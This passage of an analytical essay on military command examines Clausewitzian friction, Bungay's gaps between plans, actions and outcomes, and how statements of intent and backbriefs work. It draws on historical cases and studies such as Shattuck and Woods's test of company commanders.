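| Uncertain or imperfect information | Knowledge | Yes, because the plan depends on fewer facts |
| Friction in the narrow sense | Alignment | Partly, since it prevents misreadings but not breakdowns |
| Chance | Knowledge or effects | Yes, if the executor can find another method |
| Physical and political limits | None, if the issuer knows them | The order can state them as boundaries |
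| Unpredictable interaction with the enemy | Effects | Yes, if the executor notices in time |
| Mismatch between ends and means | Effects if the means are wrong, none if the end is | Only with the means |

Friction in the narrow sense fits this scheme of gaps and remedies less well than it seems to. Samuels illustrates the alignment gap with Clausewitz's remark that the least important man in a battalion may delay things or make them go wrong. He may do so without having misunderstood anything. A driver whose truck breaks down, for example, may know exactly what his commander wants but be unable to do it. This is an alignment gap by definition, but a better explanation of the purpose won't solve the problem.

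Danger and exertion don't belong to any single gap, because they affect the people on whom all three depend. A frightened scout overestimates the enemy, an exhausted captain misreads his order, and tired sentries fail to notice that the enemy has changed direction. Bungay leaves danger and exertion out because he derives friction from limited knowledge and independent wills. That is understandable in a book for managers, but the omission matters more when the argument is applied to soldiers, because none of the three remedies replaces the experience and drill that Clausewitz recommended. Freedom to choose a method may even make things harder for a captain who hasn't slept, since finding a route takes more effort than following one.

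A more serious omission is that the framework does not account for mistaken goals, because it measures actions and outcomes against what somebody wanted. Suppose the town beyond the river has no military value. The commander can know the ground perfectly, the captain can do exactly what the commander wants, and the reserve can take the town on schedule. All three gaps would be closed, but the men killed at the bridge would have died for nothing.

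Bungay argues that an adaptable organisation will tend to correct itself even if the overall plan is flawed. This is plausible, because subordinates judge the plan against the purpose. But if the purpose is wrong, good subordinates will pursue it more skilfully. His main example, the German army of the Second World War, illustrates the problem. He writes that it served a maniac with an "evil fantasy rather than a strategy", and that the two future superpowers still took five years to defeat it.

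### The missing gap between units

Bungay's triangle is a view up and down a hierarchy: it describes one person who issues a plan, the people who carry it out, and the results. Donald Sull, Rebecca Homkes and Charles Sull, who surveyed managers on strategy execution for the *Harvard Business Review* in 2015, instead stress coordination between units.

It seems better to add a fourth gap, a coordination gap, between what units need from one another and what they get. Imagine that two captains enter the ridge track near the bridge from opposite ends at 08:30, each with a column of trucks. Both know the purpose of their orders, have stayed within their boundaries, and have chosen the best route they could see. The trucks meet on the narrowest stretch, and neither company arrives in time. This could be called a knowledge gap, since neither captain knew about the other, or an effects gap, since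 each move had an effect that nobody expected, but the remedies for those gaps wouldn't have solved the problem. A shorter plan wouldn't have kept the columns apart, and the freedom to adapt is how both captains came to be on the track.

Bungay addresses the problem by advising leaders to divide the work into tasks that don't overlap, so that people don't get in one another's way. When a team lists its constraints, it also finds out whom it must talk to elsewhere in the organisation. In a passage quoted in notes on *The Art of Action*, Bungay writes that a strategy will fail unless the organisation's structure broadly reflects the structure of the tasks.

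He also shows how a shared purpose can settle a dispute between units. The head of a technology company told all staff that revenue growth was the ultimate aim, but that for the time being a new technology platform had priority if the two conflicted. Later, a country manager asked to borrow some of the platform's engineers for a few months to help with a client's problem. The engineers' manager refused and pointed to the statement. The two settled it in a five-minute phone call without asking anyone above them. The client accepted a temporary solution and received the new products on time six months later.

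This worked because one manager had rung the other, so both knew they had a conflict. The captains on the ridge track don't know they have one until they see each other's headlights. To prevent their collision, somebody has to allot the routes beforehand, or both captains have to report their moves early enough for somebody to compare them. Allotting routes means prescribing part of the method, which Bungay's other remedies are meant to avoid. A coordination gap therefore differs from the other three, because its remedy may be more detail.

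### What evidence Bungay offers

Parton, an admirer of the book, writes that much of it isn't hugely original, and that Bungay says so himself. Bungay adds the arrangement and the claim that it works outside armies. He supports that claim with history, consulting experience and a survey.

Bungay came to this history through his book on the North African campaign, *Alamein* (2002). He didn't believe that Erwin Rommel's genius could explain why an army of 45,000 men adapted so quickly and still acted coherently, and he concluded that it had inherited a method of command. He says the British army in the desert did not use this method, yet the British side won the battle of El Alamein. A method can help an army fight well without deciding the campaign, so it is hard to judge the method by results. Bungay also cites the 300,000 casualties that the remains of the German army inflicted around Berlin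 in 1945, but armies defending a large city tend to inflict heavy losses however their officers write orders.

As a consultant, Bungay tried the techniques on clients large and small, and he told *Acumen* that they worked. He then spent a long time checking them with organisations of different kinds, nationalities and sectors. The one drawback he reports is that a few people are terrified by the freedom because they want exact instructions and no blame. His experience is relevant, but he doesn't tell the interviewer how many clients he had or compare them with similar companies that tried something else. His clients also chose to hire him, so they probably wanted to change already.

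Joe, the manager with the bonus, is a fictional character whom Bungay "stitched together" from his experience as a consultant and teacher. His story explains the procedure well, but it isn't evidence that the procedure works. Hurst calls the invented management sessions in the book its least satisfactory part. He suspects that a company would have to train its staff as rigorously as the German General Staff or Toyota did.

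The survey has by far the largest numbers. Bungay cites a consulting firm's poll of 125,000 managers from more than 1,000 companies, most of whom said that important decisions did not quickly turn into action. This is good evidence that managers see a problem with execution, but it doesn't show how to fix it. A follower of Taylor could quote the same result to argue for better planning and tighter supervision.

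## Can more information close the knowledge gap?

More information can close part of the knowledge gap. How much it can close depends on which facts the planners lack. Findable facts are ones they could learn before giving the order. Local facts are ones only the executor can see, once he gets there. Future facts don't exist yet when the order goes out, often because someone hasn't made a decision yet.

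The weight the bridge can carry is a findable fact. An engineer can inspect the span the day before, and the battalion commander should send one if nobody has. Whether a loaded truck will slide off the ridge track this morning is a local fact, which the captain learns when his first truck tries it. He could radio the answer back and wait for a decision, but delegating the decision to him is quicker. If the enemy commander plans to choose at ten o'clock whether to attack the bridge or cross upstream, his choice is a future fact. The planner can only shorten his horizon by planning in detail up to about ten o'clock, keeping the later steps loose and then looking again. This is Moltke's rule on planning ahead.

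The same fact can change kind within an hour. When the company sets off, the 07:30 landslide is a future fact. At 07:35 it is findable if a drone is over the valley. Otherwise it is a local fact, which the captain discovers at 07:40. A planner can't sort his unknowns permanently, but sorting them helps him decide whether to send a patrol, rely on the captain or leave a line out of the order.

### What it costs to wait

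Information that can be found is worth finding, but it goes out of date. Suppose a scout checks the valley road at 05:30. His report reaches the battalion at 06:00, the staff turn it into an order by 06:45, and the captain acts on it at 07:40, when it is more than two hours old. If the commander also wants a report on the ridge track, waiting for it adds perhaps an hour, and the first report gets older in the meantime. Waiting is worthwhile when a fact will stay true for much longer than the delay, as with the strength of a bridge but not the position of an enemy column. A detailed order adds to the delay because, as Samuels points out, it takes longer to write.

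His example is Thiepval, a German position on the Somme that the British attacked on 1 July 1916. A brigade of the 36th (Ulster) Division made large gains there. All three divisional commanders then asked the corps commander to send in his reserve, but he refused because he wanted to know more before writing detailed orders for troops whose ability he doubted. German counterattacks took the ground back, and the British did not capture Thiepval until 27 September. Nobody knows what the reserve would have achieved, but the opportunity passed while the corps commander was still seeking information.

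Jim Storr, a former writer of British military doctrine, argues more generally for speed in *The Human Face of War* (2009). According to Samuels, Storr's statistical analysis found that two sides deciding at the same speed will most likely reach a stalemate, even if one decides much better. A side that decides twice as fast is almost certain to win, even with worse decisions, as long as those decisions meet a minimum standard.

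Samuels reports this without the data. He doesn't say how many cases Storr used, whether they were real battles or simulated ones, how Storr scored the quality of a decision or where the minimum lies. These details matter. Suppose that in one hour a fast commander makes two decisions, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, while a slow one makes a single decision with a 90 per cent chance. If a wrong decision does no harm, the fast commander does better, with 1.2 expected good decisions to the slow one's 0.9. If a wrong decision does as much harm as a right one does good, the fast commander's expected score is 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 and the slow one's is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The fast commander would then need to be right more than 70 per cent of the time to do better.

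This arithmetic doesn't produce Storr's stalemate either. If both commanders make one decision an hour, the more accurate one wins. Storr must be assuming something else, perhaps that each side has time to repair the damage from the other's last move. His claim seems reasonable for choices that are easy to reverse, such as which track to try first, but much less so for blowing up a bridge.

Speed does not always bring an advantage. In November 1941 Rommel drove round the southern flank of the British army in North Africa to threaten its supplies and frighten it into retreat. Samuels includes this as a warning, because the British commander, Claude Auchinleck, was not alarmed, and the operation ended in Britain's first victory of the war over German ground forces.

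### Warnings that nobody recognised

More reports don't help a planner who can't tell which of them matter. Watts's evidence is Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American codebreakers could read Japan's top-priority diplomatic messages, and the embassy in Tokyo sent excellent reports. Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had never had so complete a picture of an enemy. But the useful signals were mixed with false alarms, irrelevant reports and Japanese deception, and officers paid most attention to whatever fitted their expectations. In Hawaii they were watching for sabotage, and the prevailing theory was that Japan would attack Siberia.

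American commanders in the Philippines had less excuse, because they learned of Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck Manila. They still did not act urgently. They correctly reasoned that Japan's large carriers were all busy at Pearl Harbor, but wrongly believed that the Zero fighter could not reach the Philippines from Formosa. They needed someone to question their belief about the Zero's range, and another message about Pearl Harbor would have made no difference.

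Similarly, on the day before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the emir and his senior officials had seen secret American photographs of Iraqi forces massing on the border. They remained sure that Saddam Hussein was bluffing and would accept money, as he had in earlier crises. The photographs could not show them what he intended to do with those forces.

Watts concludes that nobody can rule out surprise, and that friction must therefore persist, since the two have the same causes. That conclusion follows, but his evidence is weaker for the claim that surprise is no less dangerous than it used to be. He points to how close the Soviet Union in 1941 and Israel in 1973 came to defeat, but a list of successful surprises leaves out the attacks that defenders saw coming.

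### Knowledge that stays where it is

For local facts, Watts borrows an argument from Friedrich Hayek, the economist who held that no central planner could run an economy because the necessary knowledge is scattered among too many people. Part of the difficulty is distance, which a good communications network could reduce. The harder part is that people discover much of what they know only while working on a particular task. The captain finds out whether the ridge track has a passing place when he considers sending trucks both ways along it, and nobody at battalion would have thought to ask him.

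Watts adds tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words, such as the ability to recognise a friend's face. His military example is aircrew who have flown together long enough to have a good idea how each other will react in an emergency. A squadron can't record that knowledge in a database and send it to headquarters.

His evidence from economics is the poor record of centrally planned economies in the twentieth century, and he admits that an analogy can't settle the matter for war. The analogy is also incomplete, because people in a market can act on their own knowledge and adjust to everybody else's by watching prices, while two captains heading for the same ridge track have no prices to watch. Hayek's argument supports letting each captain decide, but it doesn't explain how they will coordinate their decisions.

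Samuels suggests that commanders can also deal with local facts by going to look for themselves. In September 1915 a French attack in Champagne brought the German defence close to breaking. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, the new chief of staff of the German Third Army, inspected the front line himself and immediately redesigned the defence. When the French attacked again days later, they made no progress. Samuels rates this approach above the others, provided that subordinates can also act on their own initiative. But a commander can visit only one place at a time, so he has to guess correctly which one matters.

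### How far ahead a planner can see

No amount of scouting can reveal everything a planner needs to know about the future. Some future facts depend on an enemy's decision, and the enemy can change his mind. Watts notes that Egypt and Syria are now thought to have called off an attack on Israel in May 1973, which made the actual attack in October much harder to foresee. Other facts depend on processes in which tiny differences grow into large ones.

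Watts illustrates such growth with the logistic map, an equation in which each value determines the next. In one version, the next value is 4x(1 − x), where x is the current value and lies between 0 and 1. A series that starts at 0.300 continues 0.84, 0.54, 0.99. One that starts at 0.301 is almost the same for the first few steps, but by the eighth step the first series has reached 0.45 and the second 0.72, and by the tenth they are at 0.04 and 0.62. The equation contains no randomness, so the two series differ only because they started 0.001 apart.

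In this version an error doubles at each step on average, so measuring the starting value ten times more accurately adds only about three steps of useful prediction, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately adds about ten. Nobody has shown that battles multiply errors at this rate, or at any steady rate. But if war behaves even roughly like this, better sensors will extend the planning horizon only a little, at great expense.

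The weather is a more familiar example. Watts puts the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Samuels uses the weather to argue that planning can be useful even if war is chaotic. A forecaster may not know whether it will snow on a particular day in January but can still be nearly certain that January will be colder than August. Similarly, the battalion commander can set the company's departure time and expect the enemy to contest the crossing somehow, but he would be foolish to specify what the company will be doing at 13:15.

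### The promise to lift the fog

In the 1990s some American officers expected sensors and computers to let future commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield". Watts also quotes a six-month assessment at a Washington policy centre. Participants in the assessment expected information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy" that one side would get in minutes or seconds and the other would not get at all.

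They had some good evidence from the Gulf war of 1991. In late January Saddam Hussein sent forces towards Saudi Arabia, assuming they could still move safely at night. An American radar aircraft detected at least two brigades on the roads of eastern Kuwait, and air attacks stopped both before they reached the border. Commanders had long relied on darkness to hide their columns, but it did not hide these brigades.

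Watts's counter-evidence comes from the same war. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Iraqis redesigned their nuclear programme to make it hard for bombers to find. They switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, pursued three methods of enrichment at once, dispersed the work and built decoys. Near the end of the 1991 war, the coalition had still identified fewer than half of the sites, although they were findable in principle.

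The coalition also had trouble with simpler things. Low cloud over Baghdad ruined more than half of the planned stealth-bomber strikes on the second and third nights. By the fourth day of the ground offensive, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the whole campaign, did not know where his own leading units were. One of his corps had stopped for the first night when he wanted it to press on, and his ground commanders expected the Iraqis, who were already leaving, to stand and fight.

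To judge whether friction had shrunk over half a century, Watts compares the 1991 campaign against Iraq with the German conquest of France and the Low Countries in May 1940. Both were short and one-sided, and in both the loser misjudged where the main attack would come. He knows of no agreed scale for friction and doubts that anyone could devise one, so he proposes two rough indicators. The first is how quickly each side decided. In both campaigns the winner made about two moves for each of the loser's, perhaps slightly more in 1991. The second is how many workable options each side still had, which fell rapidly for both losers. Both winners also let important forces escape. Some 338,000 Allied troops got away at Dunkirk in 1940, and the parts of Iraq's Republican Guard that escaped in 1991 threatened Kuwait again in October 1994. Watts takes this as support for his view that friction persisted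 more or less undiminished.

The comparison is interesting, but it doesn't support that conclusion. Watts picked two lopsided campaigns, so the large imbalance he found in both is unsurprising. More importantly, he compares the *difference* in friction between the two sides. If new sensors halved the uncertainty of both armies, the difference might well stay the same. The absolute level matters more to somebody writing an order. A battalion commander can safely prescribe the valley road if he knows it is open, whatever the enemy knows.

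### What fighter pilots knew

Watts has better numbers for air combat. American analysts reconstructed 112 engagements in which at least one aircraft was shot down over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973. Of the crews shot down on both sides, 81 per cent either never knew they were under attack or found out too late to respond effectively. Leading pilots of the Second World War had estimated between 80 and 90 per cent. These crews lacked what pilots call situation awareness, which means knowing where everybody is, what they are doing and where they will be in a moment.

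These figures cover only the crews who were shot down. To know how much danger a lack of awareness adds, we would also need to know how many crews failed to notice an enemy and flew home anyway. A large simulator test that began in 1981 deals with part of this problem, because it recorded whole fights. It included more than 1,200 engagements, many of them with a new American missile that could hit targets beyond visual range. The missile helped, but the testers found that situation awareness was still "the single most important factor affecting engagement outcomes".

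Technology can improve that awareness a great deal. In the Gulf war, American F-15 fighters, mostly with help from radar aircraft, shot down 28 Iraqi fighters without loss. Later, other F-15s carried a data link called JTIDS, which shows each pilot which aircraft are friendly or hostile and which targets his colleagues have chosen. In early trials against the combination of fighters and radar aircraft used in the Gulf, they won by four to one or better. Watts doesn't say how many fights this ratio rests on, but the advantage is large enough to take seriously.

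The choice of targets seems especially important here. Billy Sparks, a former combat pilot who had helped to run or analyse three major air-combat tests, said he had never seen pilots divide up their targets perfectly in fights of four against four or larger. JTIDS helped by sharing information among the pilots, without needing a general on the ground to assign targets. The pilots gained both information and freedom, whereas people usually imagine a choice between a well-informed headquarters and an independent captain.

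Watts adds that the advantage would shrink if the enemy had a similar link. Both sides would then see more, and the result would again depend on which pilots made better use of what they saw.

### Drones, software and Ukraine

The current version of the 1990s argument relies on cheap drones and on software that can sort reports faster than a staff. It is stronger than the original because a captain can now have his own drone and look round the next bend before his trucks get there. Software might also pick out the few reports that matter from thousands that don't, which was the problem in 1941. It would help less if its designers made the same mistake as people did in 1941, when they expected the attack in Siberia.

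In the most extreme form of the argument, Compagnoni (2023) speculates in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* that a superintelligent AI, which doesn't exist yet, would adjust to events immediately and suffer almost no friction compared with humans. He accepts that it could not have perfect knowledge, because of the kind of sensitivity to small differences that Watts describes.

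Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, is more cautious about sensors, networks, autonomy and computing. He argues that they appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others, and that they may introduce new kinds. In his account, friction will remain part of war as long as humans are involved. Tying friction to humans may be too narrow. Human limits explain why officers misread the signals in 1941, but the logistic map is unpredictable even with no humans involved. Even if both armies replaced their captains with machines, neither machine could find out at seven what the other would decide at ten.

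The war in Ukraine should be the best test of these arguments, because both armies have used drones on a huge scale. Knežević (2025), in *Analysis of the Applicability of Clausewitzian Friction Theory in Modern Hybrid Warfare*, finds plenty of friction there, including disinformation that makes it hard for commanders to tell reality from propaganda, Russia's supply problems early in the war, and the trouble that simple, cheap drones cause for sophisticated weapons. These examples are plausible, but he gives no figures for them, so they don't show whether drones have reduced friction overall. He also endorses the view that too much information, some of it deliberately false, creates a denser fog than commanders faced in Clausewitz's day, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure this.

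His example of the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme is more useful. For months, Iranian engineers could not explain why their centrifuges kept failing or be sure that the data on their control systems were genuine. Without instruments, they would at least have known that they were guessing. An enemy likewise gains more from tampering with a commander's data when the commander relies on it heavily.

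Better sensors would have done little to prevent the failure of Russia's original plan. The Strategy Bridge's *Putin's Wars* attributes the failure partly to an assumption that Ukraine would fall quickly, and holds that Putin would probably have committed his full force at the start if he had expected a long war. It gives most weight to foreign weapons, intelligence and sanctions. Much of that help could not have been known about on the day of the invasion, because foreign governments had not yet decided how much to give. Ukrainian determination to resist was perhaps easier to find out about, but not from satellite images.

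Technology has narrowed the knowledge gap most for physical facts the enemy can't hide, such as a blocked road or a column moving at night. The remaining uncertainty is more often about what the enemy intends, and commanders now also have to worry about whether the picture they see is accurate. Sensors also let commanders see some facts that only people on the spot used to know. If the battalion commander can see the landslide on his screen as soon as the captain reaches it, he no longer has to leave the choice of road to the captain. He may still be wise to do so, since, as Moltke warned, leaders who do their subordinates' work can't finish their own.

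## Why do people misread an order, and does a statement of purpose help?

Subordinates usually fail to do what their commander wanted because the order is ambiguous, omits its purpose or conflicts with another order, or because they cannot or will not carry it out. A clearer statement of intent can settle an ambiguity, supply a missing purpose and sometimes resolve a conflict. It does little when a subordinate knows what the commander wants but lacks the troops, skill or will to do it.

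The order "Hold the bridge" is ambiguous, although every word in it is ordinary. A captain could take it to mean that the enemy must not cross, and blow the bridge up rather than lose it. He could also take it to mean that his own side must be able to cross, in which case blowing it up would defeat the purpose. Adding "so the reserve can cross" resolves the ambiguity in a way that more detail about positions and timings wouldn't.

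An order can also be clear and still leave out its purpose. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, retells a story about a Prussian major who made a tactical error by following his superior's direction. The major explained that he had learned to treat such an order as if the king had given it. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he believed the major would know when not to obey. The major could know that only if he knew what the order was for.

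Orders often clash, partly because armies issue them in several forms, from an early warning to a final confirmation (Whitworth and Hone, 2007, *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*). If the warning tells the captain to seize the bridge by 09:00 and the confirmation tells him to keep it fit for heavy vehicles, he may have to choose between a quick assault and a careful one. Knowing the purpose lets him choose the careful one, because the reserve can't use a damaged bridge. A statement of purpose wouldn't help if two superiors wanted different things. Joe, the fictional manager in Bungay's article, has a regional boss and a functional boss, and his team doesn't know who has the final say on new products, so he can only ask the two bosses.

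Inability and unwillingness are different problems, and a statement of purpose doesn't always solve either. Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* argues that intent also needs a leader at the receiving end who can turn it into coordinated action. A captain who can recite the purpose may still not know where to put his machine guns. Giving a reluctant captain a reason may persuade him to accept a dangerous position on the far bank, but it won't if he understands the reason and cares more about his own men.

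After a failure, a commander can find out whether the captain misunderstood the purpose of the order by asking him what he thought it was meant to achieve. If the answer is wrong, the commander should look at his own wording. If it is right, stating the purpose more clearly next time won't help.

### Sixteen company commanders and two surprises

Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, tested how well statements of intent work in four U.S. Army battalions. Each battalion commander received an order from the level above and wrote his own, including a statement of intent, for his four company commanders. The company commanders then wrote orders for their companies and briefed those orders back to him.

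The researchers then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's wider objective, as if the captain had found his bridge destroyed and a ford nearby. In the other, they succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next, as if he had reached the bridge at 08:00 and seen the enemy leaving the town. Shattuck and Woods judged that the intent statements contained enough information to deal with both.

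Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond to each surprise. The company commanders thought aloud on video about what they would do, and their battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his intent. Sixteen company commanders faced two surprises each, for a total of 32 cases.

The battalion commanders counted 17 of the 32 decisions as matches, or 53 per cent. Shattuck and Woods rejected six of these. In three, the company commander had stayed where he was only because he had misinterpreted the information, and staying happened to be what his superior wanted. In the other three, the company commander's decision differed substantially from his superior's, but the superior accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 per cent.

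The low figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, points out that they seem to have compared each response with the battalion commander's own solution, and not with everything his intent allowed. In three cases the commander was content with a different solution, so it presumably fell within his intent. Counting those three as matches gives 14, or 44 per cent, and Stewart suspects that some of the 15 rejected responses were acceptable too. In terms of Brown's two boxes, a solution near the corner of the small box would have counted as a failure.

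The study also has no comparison group, so its result doesn't show that intent statements fail to help. Company commanders who had received only a list of positions and timings might have done much worse. The sample is small too. Even if the 32 cases had been independent, which they weren't, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 52 per cent.

The company commanders' recorded comments are more informative than the percentage. Those who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and mentioned that they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who didn't match generally didn't refer to the intent. Some made plain mistakes, such as starting a move they had no time to finish. Others refused to act without more information, or kept to their assigned mission while something next to them threatened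 the whole operation. A better statement of intent wouldn't have taught officers how long their companies take to move, but it might have helped those who kept to their mission, if they had looked at it.

Shattuck and Woods blame the statements for part of the problem. Doctrine called for an intent statement to describe the result, but commanders often described a detailed route to it. Such a statement is useful only until something unexpected blocks the route. Woods had seen a similar weakness in a field study of technicians who used a computer system that gave step-by-step advice. In 78 per cent of cases, the path to the correct answer departed from the planned one.

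The second explanation is that a commander writes his intent with one situation in mind, and his subordinate has to interpret it later in another. Much of what the commander meant was also never in the text. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann compare intent to an iceberg, with the written statement as the visible tip and the expectations that the commander assumes everybody shares below the water. Two battalion commanders could issue the same sentence and expect quite different things from it. In Shattuck's study, company commanders who had served longer under their superiors were no better at guessing these expectations. Their time under those superiors ranged from a week to 21 months, but sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

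### What a usable statement of intent contains

The most detailed study of what commanders put in these statements is by Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions under pressure. In the early 1990s, he and his colleagues examined 35 intent statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the U.S. Army's National Training Center, with the help of seven experienced officers. They identified seven kinds of information that a subordinate might need. Klein then broke each statement into blocks of text and sorted the blocks into these categories.

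Stewart compared the results with a survey that asked 76 Australian officers to rate the importance of each kind. The table gives his rankings, which run from 1 to 8 because the Australian researchers split the objective into two items. The bridge examples are illustrative.

| Klein's element | At the bridge | Rank by use in U.S. orders | Rank by Australian rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (higher-level goals) | The reserve needs to cross to attack the town | 7 | 3 |
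| Objective (image of the outcome) | At noon heavy vehicles can cross without coming under direct fire | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Sequence of the plan | Secure the far bank, then inspect the span | 3 | 4 |
| Rationale for the plan | The enemy can only come from the far side | 4 | 7 |
| Key decisions | Whether to look for a ford if the bridge is down | 6 | 5 |
| Anti-goals (unwanted outcomes) | A sound bridge with wrecked trucks blocking it | 8 | 8 |
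| Constraints and other considerations | Stay south of the railway | 5 | 6 |

Nearly all the American statements described the objective, but only 8 of the 35 mentioned a higher-level goal. Klein thought this might be because no division or corps took part in the exercise, so commanders had no goals from that level to pass on. More than a third of the text described the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the same orders. Shattuck tells of a brigade commander at the training centre who wrote a long intent statement, most of which told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's task, he explained its purpose better than the document had, answering in some frustration that unless the battalion got it right, another unit would not be able to get through.

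Stewart thinks that American commanders may use intent to steer subordinates towards one solution, whereas British and Australian commanders use it to set the limits within which subordinates can find their own. He cites another survey, in which more than 80 per cent of 30 British officers considered the higher commander's intent more important than the task or its purpose, compared with 40 per cent of 30 Americans. But he admits that he is comparing what American officers wrote with what other officers said they valued. He also reports a British survey in which officers ranked the plan third and the purpose fourth, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the British care less about the plan.

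Three of the seven elements in Klein's list concern the plan, which current U.S. doctrine keeps out of the intent statement. The rationale is the easiest of the three to defend, because it lets the captain recognize when the plan no longer makes sense. If he knows that he is to secure the far bank because the enemy can only come from there, he will reconsider when enemy troops appear behind him. Ed Batista's *Mindreading (Leadership and Conveying Intention)* (2008), which quotes extensively from Klein's book *Sources of Power*, notes that not every statement needs all seven elements and that leaders tend to say too little about goals and too much about plans. Klein left out time and resources because he thought they would make people inflexible. At the bridge, leaving them out would go too far, since the captain has to know that the reserve arrives at noon.

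Short statements of purpose can fail too. Armchair General, a military history magazine, gives the example of a commander who wants to advance rapidly and overwhelm the enemy with violent, synchronized fire, and points out that nobody would prefer a slow advance and tame fire. A statement whose opposite is absurd can't help a subordinate choose between two sensible options. According to a 2021 article in Wavell Room, a British website on military affairs, junior commanders find modern intent paragraphs confusing.

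### Bungay's briefing, step by step

Bungay's five-step briefing is a procedure for writing a better statement of purpose. In the example, Joe meets with the staff of his development centre in Asia to work out what the company wants from them.

The group begins by stating the *intent*, which for Bungay is a task and the reason for it. Somebody proposes building a "world-class" facility, which any team could say. The group then writes that it will deliver high-quality products sooner and cost-effectively, in order to grow revenue aggressively and raise margins. This statement includes every good thing, so nobody can use it to decide what to give up.

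Next they *revise it in context*. Joe notes that the company is losing market share in the worst trading conditions in its history, and that every lost account makes recovery harder. He also looks two levels up, at what the technology group and the whole company are trying to do. Aggressive growth is clearly unrealistic, so Joe and his colleagues settle on delivering the critical products faster to let the sales channels stop the loss of market share by the end of the year. One colleague finds this uninspiring, but Joe thinks a target they can't reach would set them up for failure.

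They then choose *measures*: an agreed set of products by the end of the year, a market share no lower than at the start, and a 20 per cent cut in the region's development costs. Someone objects that the group can't stop the decline in market share alone. Joe keeps that measure because it will show whether their work is having any effect, but he will judge his staff on the tasks he gives them.

While working out the *implied tasks*, the group finds that nobody has decided which of the more than 250 products in the centre's pipeline are critical. The group makes this decision its first task, followed by speeding up the critical products, improving existing products and cutting costs. Joe marks speeding up the critical products as the main effort. If he loses people during the year, he will move engineers to it from other work.

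Joe's group has the most trouble with the *boundaries*. Its first list includes competitors and reluctant customers, but Bungay regards these as difficulties to overcome. A boundary limits what else the team may pursue or sacrifice. The group can do whatever it likes to save time as long as cost and quality stay above a minimum. For the captain, an enemy patrol on the road is a difficulty and the railway line is a boundary.

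Each of Joe's managers then does the same with his own staff. Joe's task becomes the manager's purpose, so one manager's task is to identify the critical products, and his purpose is to speed up their delivery. At the bridge, a platoon might occupy the far bank so that the company can hold the crossing. Passing intent down this way avoids a problem that the Center for Army Lessons Learned describes at a U.S. training centre. Company commanders there copied so much from the two headquarters above them that their own statements became long briefings. Businesses often do the opposite and pass a target down the hierarchy without translating it. Bach's *How to Move from Strategy to Action* gives the example of a 30 per cent growth goal, which leaves a department asking for whom, how and how fast.

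### A backbrief at the bridge

Suppose the battalion commander has given the captain the intent-based order for the bridge, and half an hour later the captain explains how he will carry it out:

> You want the reserve across the river so that it can attack the town. We leave at 07:00 by the valley road. Two platoons dig in on the east bank, and the third stays on the west bank with the mortars. I'll have the bridge clear and fit for heavy vehicles at noon. When the reserve starts crossing, it can look after itself, so I'll pull the east-bank platoons back to rest.

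The plan is sound except for its last sentence. The reserve needs two hours to cross, and while half of it is on the wrong side of the river it will depend on the captain's troops. The captain has understandably misread the intent, because his order described the state of the bridge "at noon" and left out how long he had to maintain it. The detailed version had told him to stay until 14:00. The commander corrects the order so that the company protects the crossing until the last vehicle is over.

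The captain could have repeated the original order word for word and still made the same mistake. A readback, such as a pilot repeating an altitude to an air traffic controller, catches misheard words, while a backbrief catches misunderstandings of words heard correctly, because the listener has to turn them into a plan. Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me What You've Heard*, by a former U.S. battalion commander, distinguishes a confirmation brief, which checks that people have understood the mission, from a backbrief, which clarifies what each of them will contribute.

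Bungay expects a backbrief to do three things. The executor checks his understanding. The issuer finds out what his own order implies and may change it. If several executors report together, the issuer can also look for gaps and overlaps between their plans. If both captains had been in the room, somebody might have noticed that each was thinking of the ridge track as an alternative.

Shattuck and Woods's company commanders had all briefed back, yet they matched their superiors in at most 53 per cent of cases. A plan that assumes the bridge is standing doesn't reveal what the captain would do if it weren't. Shattuck and Woods therefore recommend using hypothetical situations to check a subordinate's understanding. The battalion commander could ask, "What if the bridge is down when you get there?" If the captain says he would dig in around the ruins, he has understood the task but not its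 purpose.

Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested such questions on 166 U.S. soldiers in 49 teams. Each leader spent 45 to 75 minutes discussing scenarios and "what if" variations with his team. Afterwards, the members' answers agreed with their leader's more closely than before, by a statistically significant amount, and 70 per cent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent. The study had no control group, however, so part of the gain may have come from answering similar questions twice or from having any long conversation with the leader.

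A backbrief can also undermine the freedom it is supposed to support. A commander who hears that the captain will put his mortars on the west bank may be tempted to say he would have put them elsewhere, and after five such remarks the captain in effect has a detailed order. The commander has to judge whether the plan falls within his intent, which is harder than judging whether it is the plan he would have made.

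Klein recommends an even shorter kind of briefing. The leader tells the group what he thinks they face, what he thinks they should do, why, and what to watch for, then invites them to respond. Klein credited this format to the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who later credited it to Klein. Batista tried to find the original source and gave up.

### Can people agree more and also choose more?

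Bungay puts autonomy and alignment, meaning agreement about what to achieve and why, on separate axes, which gives four combinations of high and low. Most people instead picture control as a single scale from detailed instructions to independence, where more of one means less of the other.

| | Captain must follow a set method | Captain may choose the method |
|---|---|---|
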